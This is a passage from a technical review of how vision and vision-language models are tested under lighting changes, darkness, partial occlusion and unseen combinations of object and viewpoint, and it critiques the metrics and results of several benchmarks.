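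When only the intensity of the light varies, the effect can be modest. *LCLA* (2026) reports how often a navigation system reached its goal in one room at five brightness levels. Very low light reduced the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8% with CLIP as the vision model, and from 77.1% to 64.6% with SigLIP. No other brightness level reduced it by more than 5.8 percentage points.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that randomly changing the colours of training images made robot models more robust to lighting but worse at tasks that required telling colours apart. A version of the method that preserved hue avoided most of this loss in performance.

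### Two tests that seem to disagree

Galella and colleagues found that lighting affected the decision margin less than the camera did. In the ImageNet dataset from *PUG*, by contrast, changes of light gave the lowest accuracy of any factor for every model:

| Model | Accuracy across lights |
|---|---|
| Swin | 19.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% |
| ViT-L | 8.9% |
| FLAVA | 7.8% |
| BiT | 6.3% |
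| DINOv2 | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 400 million images | 5.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million images | 4.3% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 4.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2 billion images | 3.3% |

The settings of the two tests hardly overlap:

| | MAPS | PUG's ImageNet dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Light | power from 0.1 to 1, and direction | white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow |
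| Background | one plain colour, with varying hue and saturation | an opera house |
| Camera | varies at the same time, with distances from 1 to 8 | fixed |
| Result | change in the margin | accuracy |

Bordes and colleagues call their factor "light intensity", but its seven values are colours, six of which lack one or two of the three primary colours. MAPS never changes the colour of its lamp. The tests therefore do not contradict each other, because a model could be accurate under dim light but inaccurate under blue light.

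However, coloured light alone may not explain PUG's low scores. One image in seven has white light, so a model that recognised every object in white light and none in any other colour would score 14.3%. All the models except Swin scored less than this, so they must have failed on some objects even in white light. This suggests that the opera house, the quality of the meshes or the rendering also lowered their scores.

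The MAPS result also needs some care, because the ranking comes from a linear regression that gives each factor a separate effect. An object looks dark when the lamp is behind it, and whether the lamp is behind it depends on where the camera is. If *φ_L* and *φ_C* are the horizontal directions of the lamp and the camera, the relevant quantity is

$$\cos(\varphi_L-\varphi_C)=\cos\varphi_L\cos\varphi_C+\sin\varphi_L\sin\varphi_C$$

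Both terms are products of a lamp factor and a camera factor, so the lamp's direction could seem unimportant when averaged over all camera positions, even if backlighting caused many errors. The group's second regression includes these products and is better suited to detecting such an effect. The ranking also depends on the chosen ranges, as explained earlier.

### Distance and darkness in SynDORBench

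Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, tested how night affects vision models. They used Blender to render one person at a time in a desert, a field and a ship wharf, from 32 camera directions, in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at midnight. The camera stood 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away, which gives 187.5, 93.8 and 43.8 pixels per metre. At 23 metres, someone 1.7 metres tall is about 75 pixels high. The distances come from a European standard for surveillance cameras, which specifies how many pixels per metre a human viewer needs to detect, observe, recognise or identify someone.

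The main task was to say whether a person was visible. The group tested 16 open vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the commercial GPT-4o mini, and YOLO11x, an object detector. All are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. For the "night vision" images, software brightened the dark renderings, removed noise and raised the contrast. The table shows selected results. Those for night and night vision are averages over the three distances.

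| Model | Day, 5.4 m: accuracy | Day, 23 m: accuracy | Night: accuracy | Night: macro-F1 | Night vision: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95.1 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| LLaVAction-7B | 97.2 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9 | 93.8 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| InternVL3-1B | 100.0 | 95.1 | 75.0 | 67.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
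| Gemma 3n E2B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.3 | 52.4 | 53.1 |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the correct answers are "yes". Every daytime image apparently counts as showing a visible person, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on these images. In some night images, the person is too dark to see. Volunteers labelled whether the person was visible in 2,000 images, and a statistical model used their labels to predict the rest, with about 90% accuracy in validation.

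Macro-F1 reveals the problem. F1 combines how often a given answer is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches, and macro-F1 averages this over "yes" and "no". If a share *p* of the images show a visible person, a model that always answers "yes" has

$$\text{accuracy}=p,\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}+0\right)=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

At 5.4 metres at night, Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 92.7% and a macro-F1 of 51.3%. A model that reached the same accuracy by always answering "yes" would have a macro-F1 of 48.1%. Gemma 3 4B's high accuracy may therefore reflect its tendency to answer "yes" more than its visual ability, although Yee and colleagues list it among the best models overall.

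Darkness reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-1B and the two Gemma 3n models much more than distance did. Moving the camera from 5.4 to 23 metres by day lowered their accuracy by at most about 6 points, while changing from day to night at 5.4 metres lowered it by 19 to 25. Both changes made YOLO11x perform much worse. Its results also depend on the confidence threshold for reporting a person, which a user can lower.

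Yee and colleagues write that no model reached a macro-F1 of 80% at night. That is true of the averages, but Gemma 3n E4B reached 81.2% at 23 metres, up from 59.3% at 5.4 metres. The model probably did not see distant people better. At close range very few images count as "not visible", so even a modest number of wrong "no" answers sharply lowers the F1 for "no". At 23 metres, the numbers of "visible" and "not visible" images are more even. Macro-F1 is therefore suitable for comparing models at one distance, but not for comparing distances.

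Night-vision software helped most of the models in the table, and raised InternVL3-1B's macro-F1 at 23 metres from 71.5% to 84.2%. The software added no light to the scene, so the dark images must already have contained information that the model had not used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse with the processed images than with the dark ones.

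## Testing partial occlusion

Objects in everyday scenes often stand partly behind other things. *Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks* (Chandler and Mingolla, 2016) points out that collections like ImageNet rarely show heavy occlusion, because people choose which poses to photograph. A tester therefore has to create the occlusion or search for pictures that contain it.

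### Four ways to hide part of an object

The easiest way to simulate occlusion is to delete parts of the image, usually by turning small squares black. The rest of the image stays the same, but the squares form a pattern, and a model may react to that instead of the missing information.

Pasting a picture of another object over the target looks more natural, but the cut-out has sharp edges and its own lighting. The pasted object may also belong to one of the model's categories. If its position is random, the part of the target it hides is random too.

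A renderer can put a 3D object, called the occluder, between the camera and the target, so that its perspective and lighting match the scene. The occluder may also cast a shadow on the visible part of the target. Cycles can hide the occluder from the camera while keeping its shadow, so the experimenter can test the effect of the shadow alone.

Photographs of real occlusion have none of these artefacts, but they don't isolate the effect of occlusion, because the occluded objects also differ from the fully visible ones in size, distance and surroundings. The occluder is also often the same kind of object as the target. If one zebra stands in front of another, a model can answer "zebra" correctly from the one in front without recognising the one behind.

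### Measuring how much is hidden

The usual measure is the occluded fraction, the share of the target's pixels that the occluder hides:

$$o=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

A renderer can calculate the occluded fraction of a target exactly. It first draws the scene without the occluder, with a mask marking the target's pixels, and counts those pixels to get *A_full*. It then adds the occluder, draws the mask again from the same camera position and counts the remaining pixels to get *A_visible*. If a mug covers 10,000 pixels and a box leaves 6,500 of them visible, the occluded fraction is 1 − 6,500/10,000 = 0.35.

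In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this measure to build occluded scenes for robots automatically. Their program tries to place the occluder at positions along the line from the camera to the target and rejects any that hide too little or almost all of the target. It also leaves out occluders that could be confused with objects in the task. They call the most occluded quarter of each set of tasks "heavy", so the word can mean different amounts of occlusion in different sets.

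Occluders that cover the same fraction of an object can hide very different information. A box that covers 15% of a mug may hide the whole handle or only a patch of its side. The experimenter can account for this by calculating the hidden fraction of each part separately. The arrangement of the visible pieces also matters. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) uses two sets of occluded objects from COCO, a large photographic dataset, and describes one set, in which the occluder splits the object into several pieces, as harder.

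### Sliding an object in front of the target

The occlusion test in NVD, the dataset by Ruiz and colleagues, uses a stone bookend, a red die and a green L-shaped block as occluders, none of which has an ImageNet category. Each one moves from left to right across the picture, passing directly between the camera and the target. The reference condition is the same scene without the occluder, and the score is the conserved-prediction rate.

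ConvNeXt and Swin both lost many correct predictions, and did worst when the occluder was in the centre. In that position, every Swin model kept more of its correct predictions than the ConvNeXt model of the same size. When the occluder was further to the side, the two performed about equally, though Swin was often slightly ahead.

These results are hard to compare with other tests because they depend on the occluder's position, not on the occluded fraction. A die in the centre may hide most of a baseball but only a little of a microwave. Sorting the same images by occluded fraction would solve this problem.

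### Why deleting patches can give a different answer

Earlier work had suggested a much larger advantage for transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. With half the squares black, the small version of the transformer DeiT still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters, classified 0.1% correctly. A larger DeiT scored 37% with 90% of the image blacked out.

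Ruiz and colleagues repeated this test with ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even with half the image missing. It was slightly less accurate than Swin up to that point and much less accurate beyond it. ResNet-50's failure therefore can't be due to convolution itself.

Part of the explanation is that ResNet-50 reacts to the black squares themselves. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that as they blacked out more squares, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", even when they removed the least important parts of the picture first. Training on images with half the squares missing greatly reduced the problem. Their comparison with a transformer favoured the transformer, because they deleted the missing squares from its input, whereas in a real scene nobody tells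 the model which squares to ignore.

The size and position of the squares also favour some transformers. ViT and DeiT divide the image into the same 16-pixel squares that Naseer and colleagues blackened, so each patch is either intact or completely black. The edge of a real occluder cuts through patches, so some contain parts of both the target and the occluder.

Blackening random squares of an image also tends to leave some of each object part visible. Suppose a mug's handle covers four of the image's 196 squares. Blackening a random half of the squares hides the entire handle only about 6% of the time, whereas a box placed in front of the handle hides it every time. A model that can recognize an object from scattered fragments may still fail when a whole part is missing.

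### OccludedPASCAL3D+ and networks built from parts

Much of the research on occlusion has used images of vehicles with other things pasted over them. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) covered 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of each vehicle in photographs from the PASCAL3D+ dataset with white boxes, random noise, textured patches or cut-out pictures of real objects. A test of this kind, called OccludedPASCAL3D+, is still in use. For example, *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) uses it to test how well models estimate an object's pose.

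The group designed CompositionalNets for this problem. These networks replace the last stage of an ordinary convolutional network with a model of the parts each category should have and where they should be. Leaving out the details of viewpoint, the score for category *y* is roughly

$$S_y=\sum_i \max\bigl(\log p(f_i\mid y),\ \log p(f_i\mid \text{occluder})\bigr)$$

where *f_i* is the list of features at position *i* in the image. The first term measures how well the features fit category *y* at that position, and the second how well they fit a general model of occluders. If a tree trunk covers a car's wheel, the features there fit "car" badly, which would normally count against the correct answer. With this formula, the occluder model takes over at that position. Its value is the same for every category, so the trunk limits the damage and the visible parts decide the answer.

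All the networks in the table trained only on vehicles without added occlusion. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Nothing hidden | 40–60% hidden by real objects | 60–80% hidden by white boxes | 60–80% hidden by real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.1 | 73.4 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| CompositionalNet based on ResNeXt | 99.7 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |

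CompositionalNets had a smaller advantage on real occlusion. On COCO photographs of vehicles with 60–80% hidden, ResNeXt scored 75.3% and its CompositionalNet version 87.7%. After both had trained on COCO vehicles, including copies with pasted occluders, they scored 89.0% and 91.8%. The test had only 73 photographs at this level of occlusion, so the remaining difference is two images. This result suggests that training can remove most of the gap, at least for vehicles, although Kortylewski and colleagues say that ordinary networks stay fragile even after training on occlusion.

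The method also had trouble with a wider range of objects. In a test with 100 ImageNet categories and 60–80% of the object hidden, the best CompositionalNet scored 16.0%, compared with 10.5% for a ResNeXt trained on images with random squares removed.

### People and models on real occlusion

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, built a larger test called IRUO from video frames of 23 categories, such as parrots and tigers. They fine-tuned every model on unoccluded examples. Twenty people each labelled 200 images, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst relative to others who saw the same images. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

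| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin, trained with blended images | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

The best model was nearly as accurate as people. Under heavy occlusion, the gap was 2.8 points, or about five of the 184 images at each level. CompositionalNet did worst, and Kassaw and colleagues suggest that IRUO's scenes and categories are too varied for it. The results do not separate zebras hidden by other zebras from zebras hidden by trees, so some correct answers may be based on the occluder instead of the hidden animal.

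The group also pasted five kinds of artificial occluder onto the unoccluded images and compared how 14 model versions ranked under real and artificial occlusion. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the rankings were unrelated, and the group concludes that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for comparing models. There was at least one large exception, ViT-B, which ranked eighth on real occlusion but last with every artificial occluder when up to half of the object was hidden. On the full test set, the best Swin scored 59.7% when real objects hid more than half of the target, but between 73.1% and 79.3% with the artificial occluders. Artificial occlusion would therefore greatly overestimate accuracy in these videos, though the occluded video frames may also be harder in other ways.

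Swin had more trouble with fine occluders, such as fences and leaves, than with solid ones. It did almost as well as people when a solid grey box hid most of the target, but fell clearly behind when grids or slanted lines hid the same amount. In a second experiment, occluding squares of 1 to 4 pixels hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 or 16. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, and the researchers suggest that larger squares cover whole patches, which the model can then ignore. Only five people took part in each experiment, labelling 50 images each.

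### Too little evidence, or the wrong object

A model can give a wrong answer under occlusion because too little of the target is visible or because the model responds to the occluder.

As with unusual poses, people's answers to the same images help show whether the visible part was enough to identify the object. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, pasted two to four objects over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60–80% of the vehicle. People had unlimited time to type the vehicle's name and scored 93.3%, compared with 62.6% for VGG-16, the best of three ordinary networks. The human score is somewhat inflated because the group discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers for fitting none of the five vehicle types or more than one. If all of those counted as errors, people would score about 73%, still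 better than the networks.

The second kind of failure is easy to produce by accident. Zhu and colleagues point out that a cat in front of a car activates the parts of a network that respond to fur, whereas a plain box would not. They also tested a network with an added memory that fills in missing features. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks hid the objects, but did not help when real objects hid them.

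Ruiz and colleagues chose occluders that have no ImageNet category. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a die may still resemble an object in one of those categories. NVD's lenient top-five rule can also hide this kind of error.

Even the colour of a plain occluder affects recognition accuracy. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, covered objects in 80 photographs with bars that were black, the colour of the object or the colour of the scene. Older convolutional networks and the transformer Swin did worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones. The other two transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did slightly worse with scene-coloured bars. People saw the occluded picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and said whether both showed the same kind of object. Their accuracy was 87.4%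 with black bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured ones, a statistically significant difference.

With a renderer, the experimenter can change only the occluder's material and keep its shape and position, so exactly the same pixels of the target stay visible. If people recognise the target but the model fails with every material, the visible part was probably not enough for the model. If the model succeeds with some materials and fails with others, the occluder's appearance contributed to the failures. The experimenter can also render the occluder alone. If the model gives the same wrong label, it was probably labelling the occluder.

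### Vision-language models and hidden things

Vision-language models seem to recognise partly hidden objects fairly well. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) reports relatively strong performance when patches of the image are missing, and attributes it to the transformers that process the images. In newer tests, models must answer harder questions, about the occlusion itself or what lies behind the occluder.

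Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, added computer-generated objects to photographs and wrote 4,588 multiple-choice questions about the results. The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2% on average over five tasks, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for guessing. One task was to say whether an object was partly hidden. People got 96.7% of these questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.7%, but Claude 4 Opus scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing. Most models answered "no" too often. In another task, the models had to choose the correct description of the whole object from four similar ones. Their average accuracy was 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least two fifths were. These results don't show that the models would fail to name the object. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about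 the best models of late 2026.

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, tested whether models can count objects they cannot see. Each image shows objects in a regular pattern, such as cups in a grid, with a black box over some of them, and the model has to give the total as if the pattern continued behind the box. If the true number is *y* and the answer is *ŷ*, the error in percent is

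$$100\cdot\frac{|y-\hat y|}{y+\hat y}$$

The table shows average errors, so lower is better. The human results come from 100 occluded images of each type. GPT-4o's errors on those images were 14.1% and 8.4%.

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Drawn dots and squares, no box | Drawn dots and squares, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Average of four models | 21.1 | 27.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
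| People | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |

Most of GPT-4o's error on the photographs was already there before the box was added, so its score with the box mainly reflects poor counting. The increase in error after adding the box is a better measure of the difficulty of occlusion, but it can also be misleading, because mistakes in counting the visible objects can offset mistakes in counting the hidden ones.

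A useful baseline is a program that counts the visible objects perfectly and ignores the hidden ones. Its error is 100*h*/(2 − *h*) percent, where *h* is the share of objects the box hides. On average, the box hid about 14 of 61 objects in the photographs, which gives an error of roughly 13%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's. In the drawings it hid 2.7 of 10, which gives about 16%. GPT-4o's error there was only 9.7%, so it must have inferred some of the hidden objects. CountGD, a real counting program that cannot infer hidden objects, had an error of 10.3% on 149 of the photographs with the box and beat all four vision-language models.

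## Testing combinations absent from training

The tests described so far change the scenes shown to a model that has already been trained. An experimenter who also controls the training images can test whether a model recognises a mug from above when it was trained on other objects from above but on mugs only from other angles. The experimenter renders every combination of two factors, such as object and viewpoint, trains the model on some combinations and tests it on the rest.

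In the grid below, the columns are camera heights in degrees above the object's level.

| | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | new combination | seen | seen | seen | new value |
| Teapot | seen | new combination | seen | seen | new value |
| Bowl | seen | seen | new combination | seen | new value |
| Shoe | seen | seen | seen | new combination | new value |
| Hammer | seen | seen | seen | seen | new value |

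No training image shows anything from 80 degrees, so the last column tests an unseen value. The cells marked "new combination" pair an object with a height when both appear in training, but never together. For example, the training images include mugs from three other heights and four other objects from 0 degrees, but no mugs from 0 degrees.

A collection of photographs would contain very few images of some combinations. A renderer can produce the same number of images for every combination, using the same objects and the same range of lights. The experimenter can also be sure that a combination is absent from training if the model starts from random weights, but a pretrained model's earlier training data may have included it.

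### How missing cells create a shortcut

Leaving cells out of training makes category and viewpoint correlated. In the grid, no training image shows a mug from 0 degrees, so the model can reduce its training error by lowering the score for "mug" whenever the camera is level with the object. On the held-out cell, this shortcut lowers the score of the correct category.

The strength of the correlation is easy to calculate for a balanced grid. Suppose there are *n* categories and *n* viewpoints, each category appears from *k* viewpoints, each viewpoint appears with *k* categories, and every seen cell has the same number of images. The mutual information, which measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the category, is

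$$I=\log_2\frac{n}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

For a five-by-five grid, this is 2.32 bits when *k* = 1, 1.32 when *k* = 2, 0.32 when *k* = 4 and zero when the grid is full. At *k* = 1 the viewpoint determines the category, so a model could classify every training image correctly without using the object's shape.

### Cars from unseen angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran this experiment on rendered cars. Their Biased-Cars dataset contains 15,000 images of five car models in city streets, with varied paint, lighting, clutter and occlusion. The viewpoints run from the car's front to its side, and the group divided them into five 18-degree ranges. Each network had to predict both the car model and the viewpoint range.

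The group held out five of the 25 cells, one in each row and column, and trained networks on increasing numbers of the others. Every training set had 3,400 images, so ten cells would get 340 images each and twenty cells 170 each. Networks trained on more cells did better on the held-out combinations and somewhat worse on new images of combinations they had seen. The score was the geometric mean of the accuracies for car model and viewpoint, which did not always rise steadily individually.

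The score still rose when the group began with the angles closest to the held-out ones and added more and more distant ones. They ran this version because a larger set of cells is more likely to include close angles, which could have explained the earlier gain. The pattern appeared in photographs as well as rendered images, in a collection of toy vehicles on a turntable called iLab-2M.

But adding cells both shows each car from more angles and weakens the correlation between car and angle. Going from two cells per row to four reduces their mutual information from 1.32 bits to 0.32. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep all twenty cells but give some far more images than others, which would strengthen the correlation without removing any angles.

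Network design also affected the results. The group compared a shared network, which uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks, with a pair of separate networks, one per task. The shared network was equal or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were much better on unseen ones. Extra capacity does not explain this advantage, since the separate networks still did better with an eighth as many units as a widened shared network. An ordinary classifier only names the object, so it resembles one of the separate networks, and results from shared networks may underestimate how well it handles unseen combinations.

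Madan and colleagues explain these results by the behaviour of individual units in the network's last convolutional layer. A unit is selective if it responds more to one category than to the rest, and invariant if its response to that category stays the same from every angle. Let *â* be the unit's average response to its preferred category, *ā* its average response to the others, and *a_j* its response to the preferred category from viewpoint *j*, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

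$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I_v=1-\bigl(\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j\bigr),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S\,I_v}$$

where *S* is the selectivity, *I_v* the invariance and *Γ* the specialisation score. Suppose a unit responds only to the Ford Thunderbird, at 1.0 from some angles and 0.9 from others. Its selectivity is 1, its invariance 0.9 and its specialisation about 0.95. A unit that responds to the Thunderbird only from the front is just as selective, but its invariance is 0, and so is its specialisation. Such a unit is no help in recognising the car from the side.

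The typical specialisation score rose as the group added combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. The higher score in separate networks makes sense because a shared network has to keep viewpoint information for its second task, which makes it harder for its units to become insensitive to it. The group acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. Switching off the specialised units and measuring the effect on the held-out cells would be a more direct test.

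### Animals with unseen backgrounds and textures

In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on parts of their dataset of 70 animals and 64 backgrounds. When trained on 50 of the backgrounds, the model recognised the animal in 80% of images with the other 14, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. When trained on only 30, it was much less accurate on the remaining 34. The dataset has only one mesh per animal, so the 80% applies to those particular meshes against new backgrounds.

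These tests use unseen values. The group changed them to test unseen combinations by showing the network some of the animals on every background, and accuracy on the remaining animals fell. When the group did the same with texture, a network trained on a single texture did better on the other textures if its training set also included ten animals in every texture.

The planted shortcut would produce such a fall. If ten animals appear on all 64 backgrounds and the other 60 on only 50, the last 14 backgrounds occur in training only behind those ten animals. The network can learn that such a background means one of the ten, which is wrong for every test image. But the texture experiment has the same planted shortcut, so the benefit of the extra images must have outweighed its effect there.

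One likely reason is that the network had more to learn about texture. Training on fifty backgrounds may already have taught it to ignore the background, but training on a single texture would not teach it to ignore texture. The number of images may also have mattered. If the group used all the available images, showing ten animals on the 14 extra backgrounds would add 6,720 images to 168,000, an increase of 4%, while showing ten animals in the three extra textures would add 23,040 to 53,760, or 43%.

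Separating these explanations would require training sets of equal size, as in the car experiment, and a version of the background test that starts from a single background. The group used neither. These results also come from only one kind of network.

Size gave a third pattern, in which training on medium-sized animals worked well for small and large ones, but training only on small animals worked less well for the other sizes. Perhaps small pictures lack details that the network must be trained on to work well on close views.

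### Simple shapes and disentangled features

Much of the earlier work on unseen combinations used simple images. dSprites contains flat shapes with varying position, size and rotation. Shapes3D shows a single object in a room with coloured walls and floor, and MPI3D shows an object on a robotic arm.

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) found that disentangled features were not enough for models to handle the harder kinds of new combination. Features are disentangled if separate numbers encode separate factors, for example one for colour and another for size. Many researchers had hoped that such features would solve the problem, because a new combination would then only be a new pairing of familiar numbers. The models in the study had to redraw images from these features, and they still struggled with the harder combinations when the researchers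 gave them the true factors directly.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, studied the opposite task, which is to read the factors from an image. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds. For the combination test on MPI3D, the arm could take 40 horizontal and 40 vertical positions, and the training set contained only images in which at least one of the two was among the first six. That is about 28% of all the images. (One of the paper's tables gives the training and test shares the other way round, but the text and the list of excluded values support this reading.)

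The table shows R² in percent for unseen combinations. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. CoordConv is a convolutional network that also receives each pixel's coordinates, and β-VAE is a model trained without labels to produce disentangled features. On random splits of the same data, every other network in the table scored at least 98.6.

| Network | Shapes3D | dSprites, rotations under 90° | MPI3D photographs |
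|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100.0 | 53.3 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 26.3 |
| DenseNet | 99.3 | 97.6 | 44.0 |
| CoordConv | 99.3 | 99.1 | 27.7 |
| β-VAE | 99.6 | 4.3 | −6.2 |

A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same as before, so without the limit on rotation, dSprites includes images whose rotation no model could determine. Schott and colleagues write that large drops remain after this correction. That is true of most networks, but with the limit in place, DenseNet and CoordConv handled the unseen combinations almost perfectly.

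Shapes3D is probably easy because the floor, wall and object are in much the same place in every image, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot, as the researchers suggest. In MPI3D, the network first has to find the arm. Rendering doesn't explain the failure on MPI3D, because ResNet-50 scored similarly for unseen combinations on the dataset's rendered version (23.4) and on its photographs (26.3).

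Schott and colleagues also fed the true factors into the small network that makes the final predictions, and it generalised almost perfectly. This seems to contradict the result of Montero and colleagues only because the tasks differ. The small network only had to copy each factor from input to output, while the models in the other study had to generate images of a combination they had never generated. Good features can therefore make unseen combinations easy to classify but still hard to generate.

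In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues investigated whether such models fail when they encode the new image or when they redraw it. According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), they suggested that the models fail because they do not divide the image into its parts. The 2024 study tested this idea with Slot Attention, which assigns different parts of an image to different sets of features. Slot Attention succeeded with new pairs of shape and colour in Shapes3D, but failed in dSprites when half of the heart's rotations were missing from training.

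Changing an object's colour leaves its outline the same, but rotating the object moves every part of the outline, in a way that depends on the shape. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) similarly describes later work by Montero's group as showing that highly disentangled models still fail when the factors interact.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, treated the number of images and the number of combinations as separate variables. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights on combinations of two factors, using Shapes3D, coloured digits, rendered animals and other images. When each factor had three values and training included two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but accuracy at recognising digits fell by around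 78% on unseen combinations.

Quadrupling the number of images hardly helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones. But each value appeared in only one combination in this experiment, so each factor completely determined the other. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can't learn which cue belongs to which label, however many red 3s it sees. Quadrupling the images in a grid with two or more combinations per value would have been a better test of whether extra images help.

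Adding combinations had a large effect, which the researchers describe in three phases. "Readable" in the table means a linear classifier trained on all the combinations could recover each factor from the network's features.

| Share of combinations in training | Factors readable from the features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | less than 80% | about the level of guessing |
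| 25 to 75% | about 100% | 60 to 80% |
| over 75% | about 100% | over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain the information, but a classifier trained on the seen combinations decodes it incorrectly on unseen ones. The accuracies are somewhat too high because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version of each network.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks on artificial tasks without images, each combining up to three of 16 modules. On unseen combinations, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on how the researchers described the task to the network. The number of training tasks needed to reach 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Scaling the data here meant adding new combinations, so this study agrees with the previous one on this point, although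 its title suggests otherwise.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better when they had enough data. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual reasoning, found no noticeable improvement between 1 million and 25 million parameters with 100,000 training examples. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both results would make sense if extra capacity helps only when the training set covers enough combinations.

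### When a few combinations are enough

In the networks that generalised best, Uselis and colleagues found features that were close to additive:

$$f(i,j)\approx u_i+v_j$$

Here *f(i,j)* is the list of features for an image with value *i* of the first factor and *j* of the second, and *u_i* and *v_j* are the contributions of the two values. Suppose the training set contains a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. If the features are exactly additive, those of a blue square follow from the other three:

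$$f(\text{blue, square})=f(\text{blue, circle})+f(\text{red, square})-f(\text{red, circle})$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that training on two combinations per value is then enough for a linear classifier to classify all the others correctly, as long as the contributions of different values are sufficiently independent.

The seen cells must also be linked, so that any one can be reached from any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on seen cells. Suppose the training set contains red and blue squares and circles, along with green and yellow stars and hearts. Every color and shape appears in two combinations, but the images don't show how much of the difference between a red square and a green star is due to color and how much to shape. The features of a red star therefore remain unknown.

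Redhardt and colleagues prove that their tasks need a similar condition, and their networks did worse without it. Every module also had to appear in training. Performance fell when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. If the same holds for rendered images, the rarest viewpoints need attention first, and extra images of common ones are harmless.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later studied whether additive features are necessary as well as sufficient. They assume that a linear classifier trained on fixed features gets every combination right after training on any permitted set of combinations, and that it gives the same probabilities whichever permitted set was used. For factors with two values each, they prove that the features must then be additive and that different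 factors must change them in perpendicular directions. One kind of permitted set contains a reference combination and, for each factor, a combination that changes only that factor, as in a one-factor-at-a-time design.

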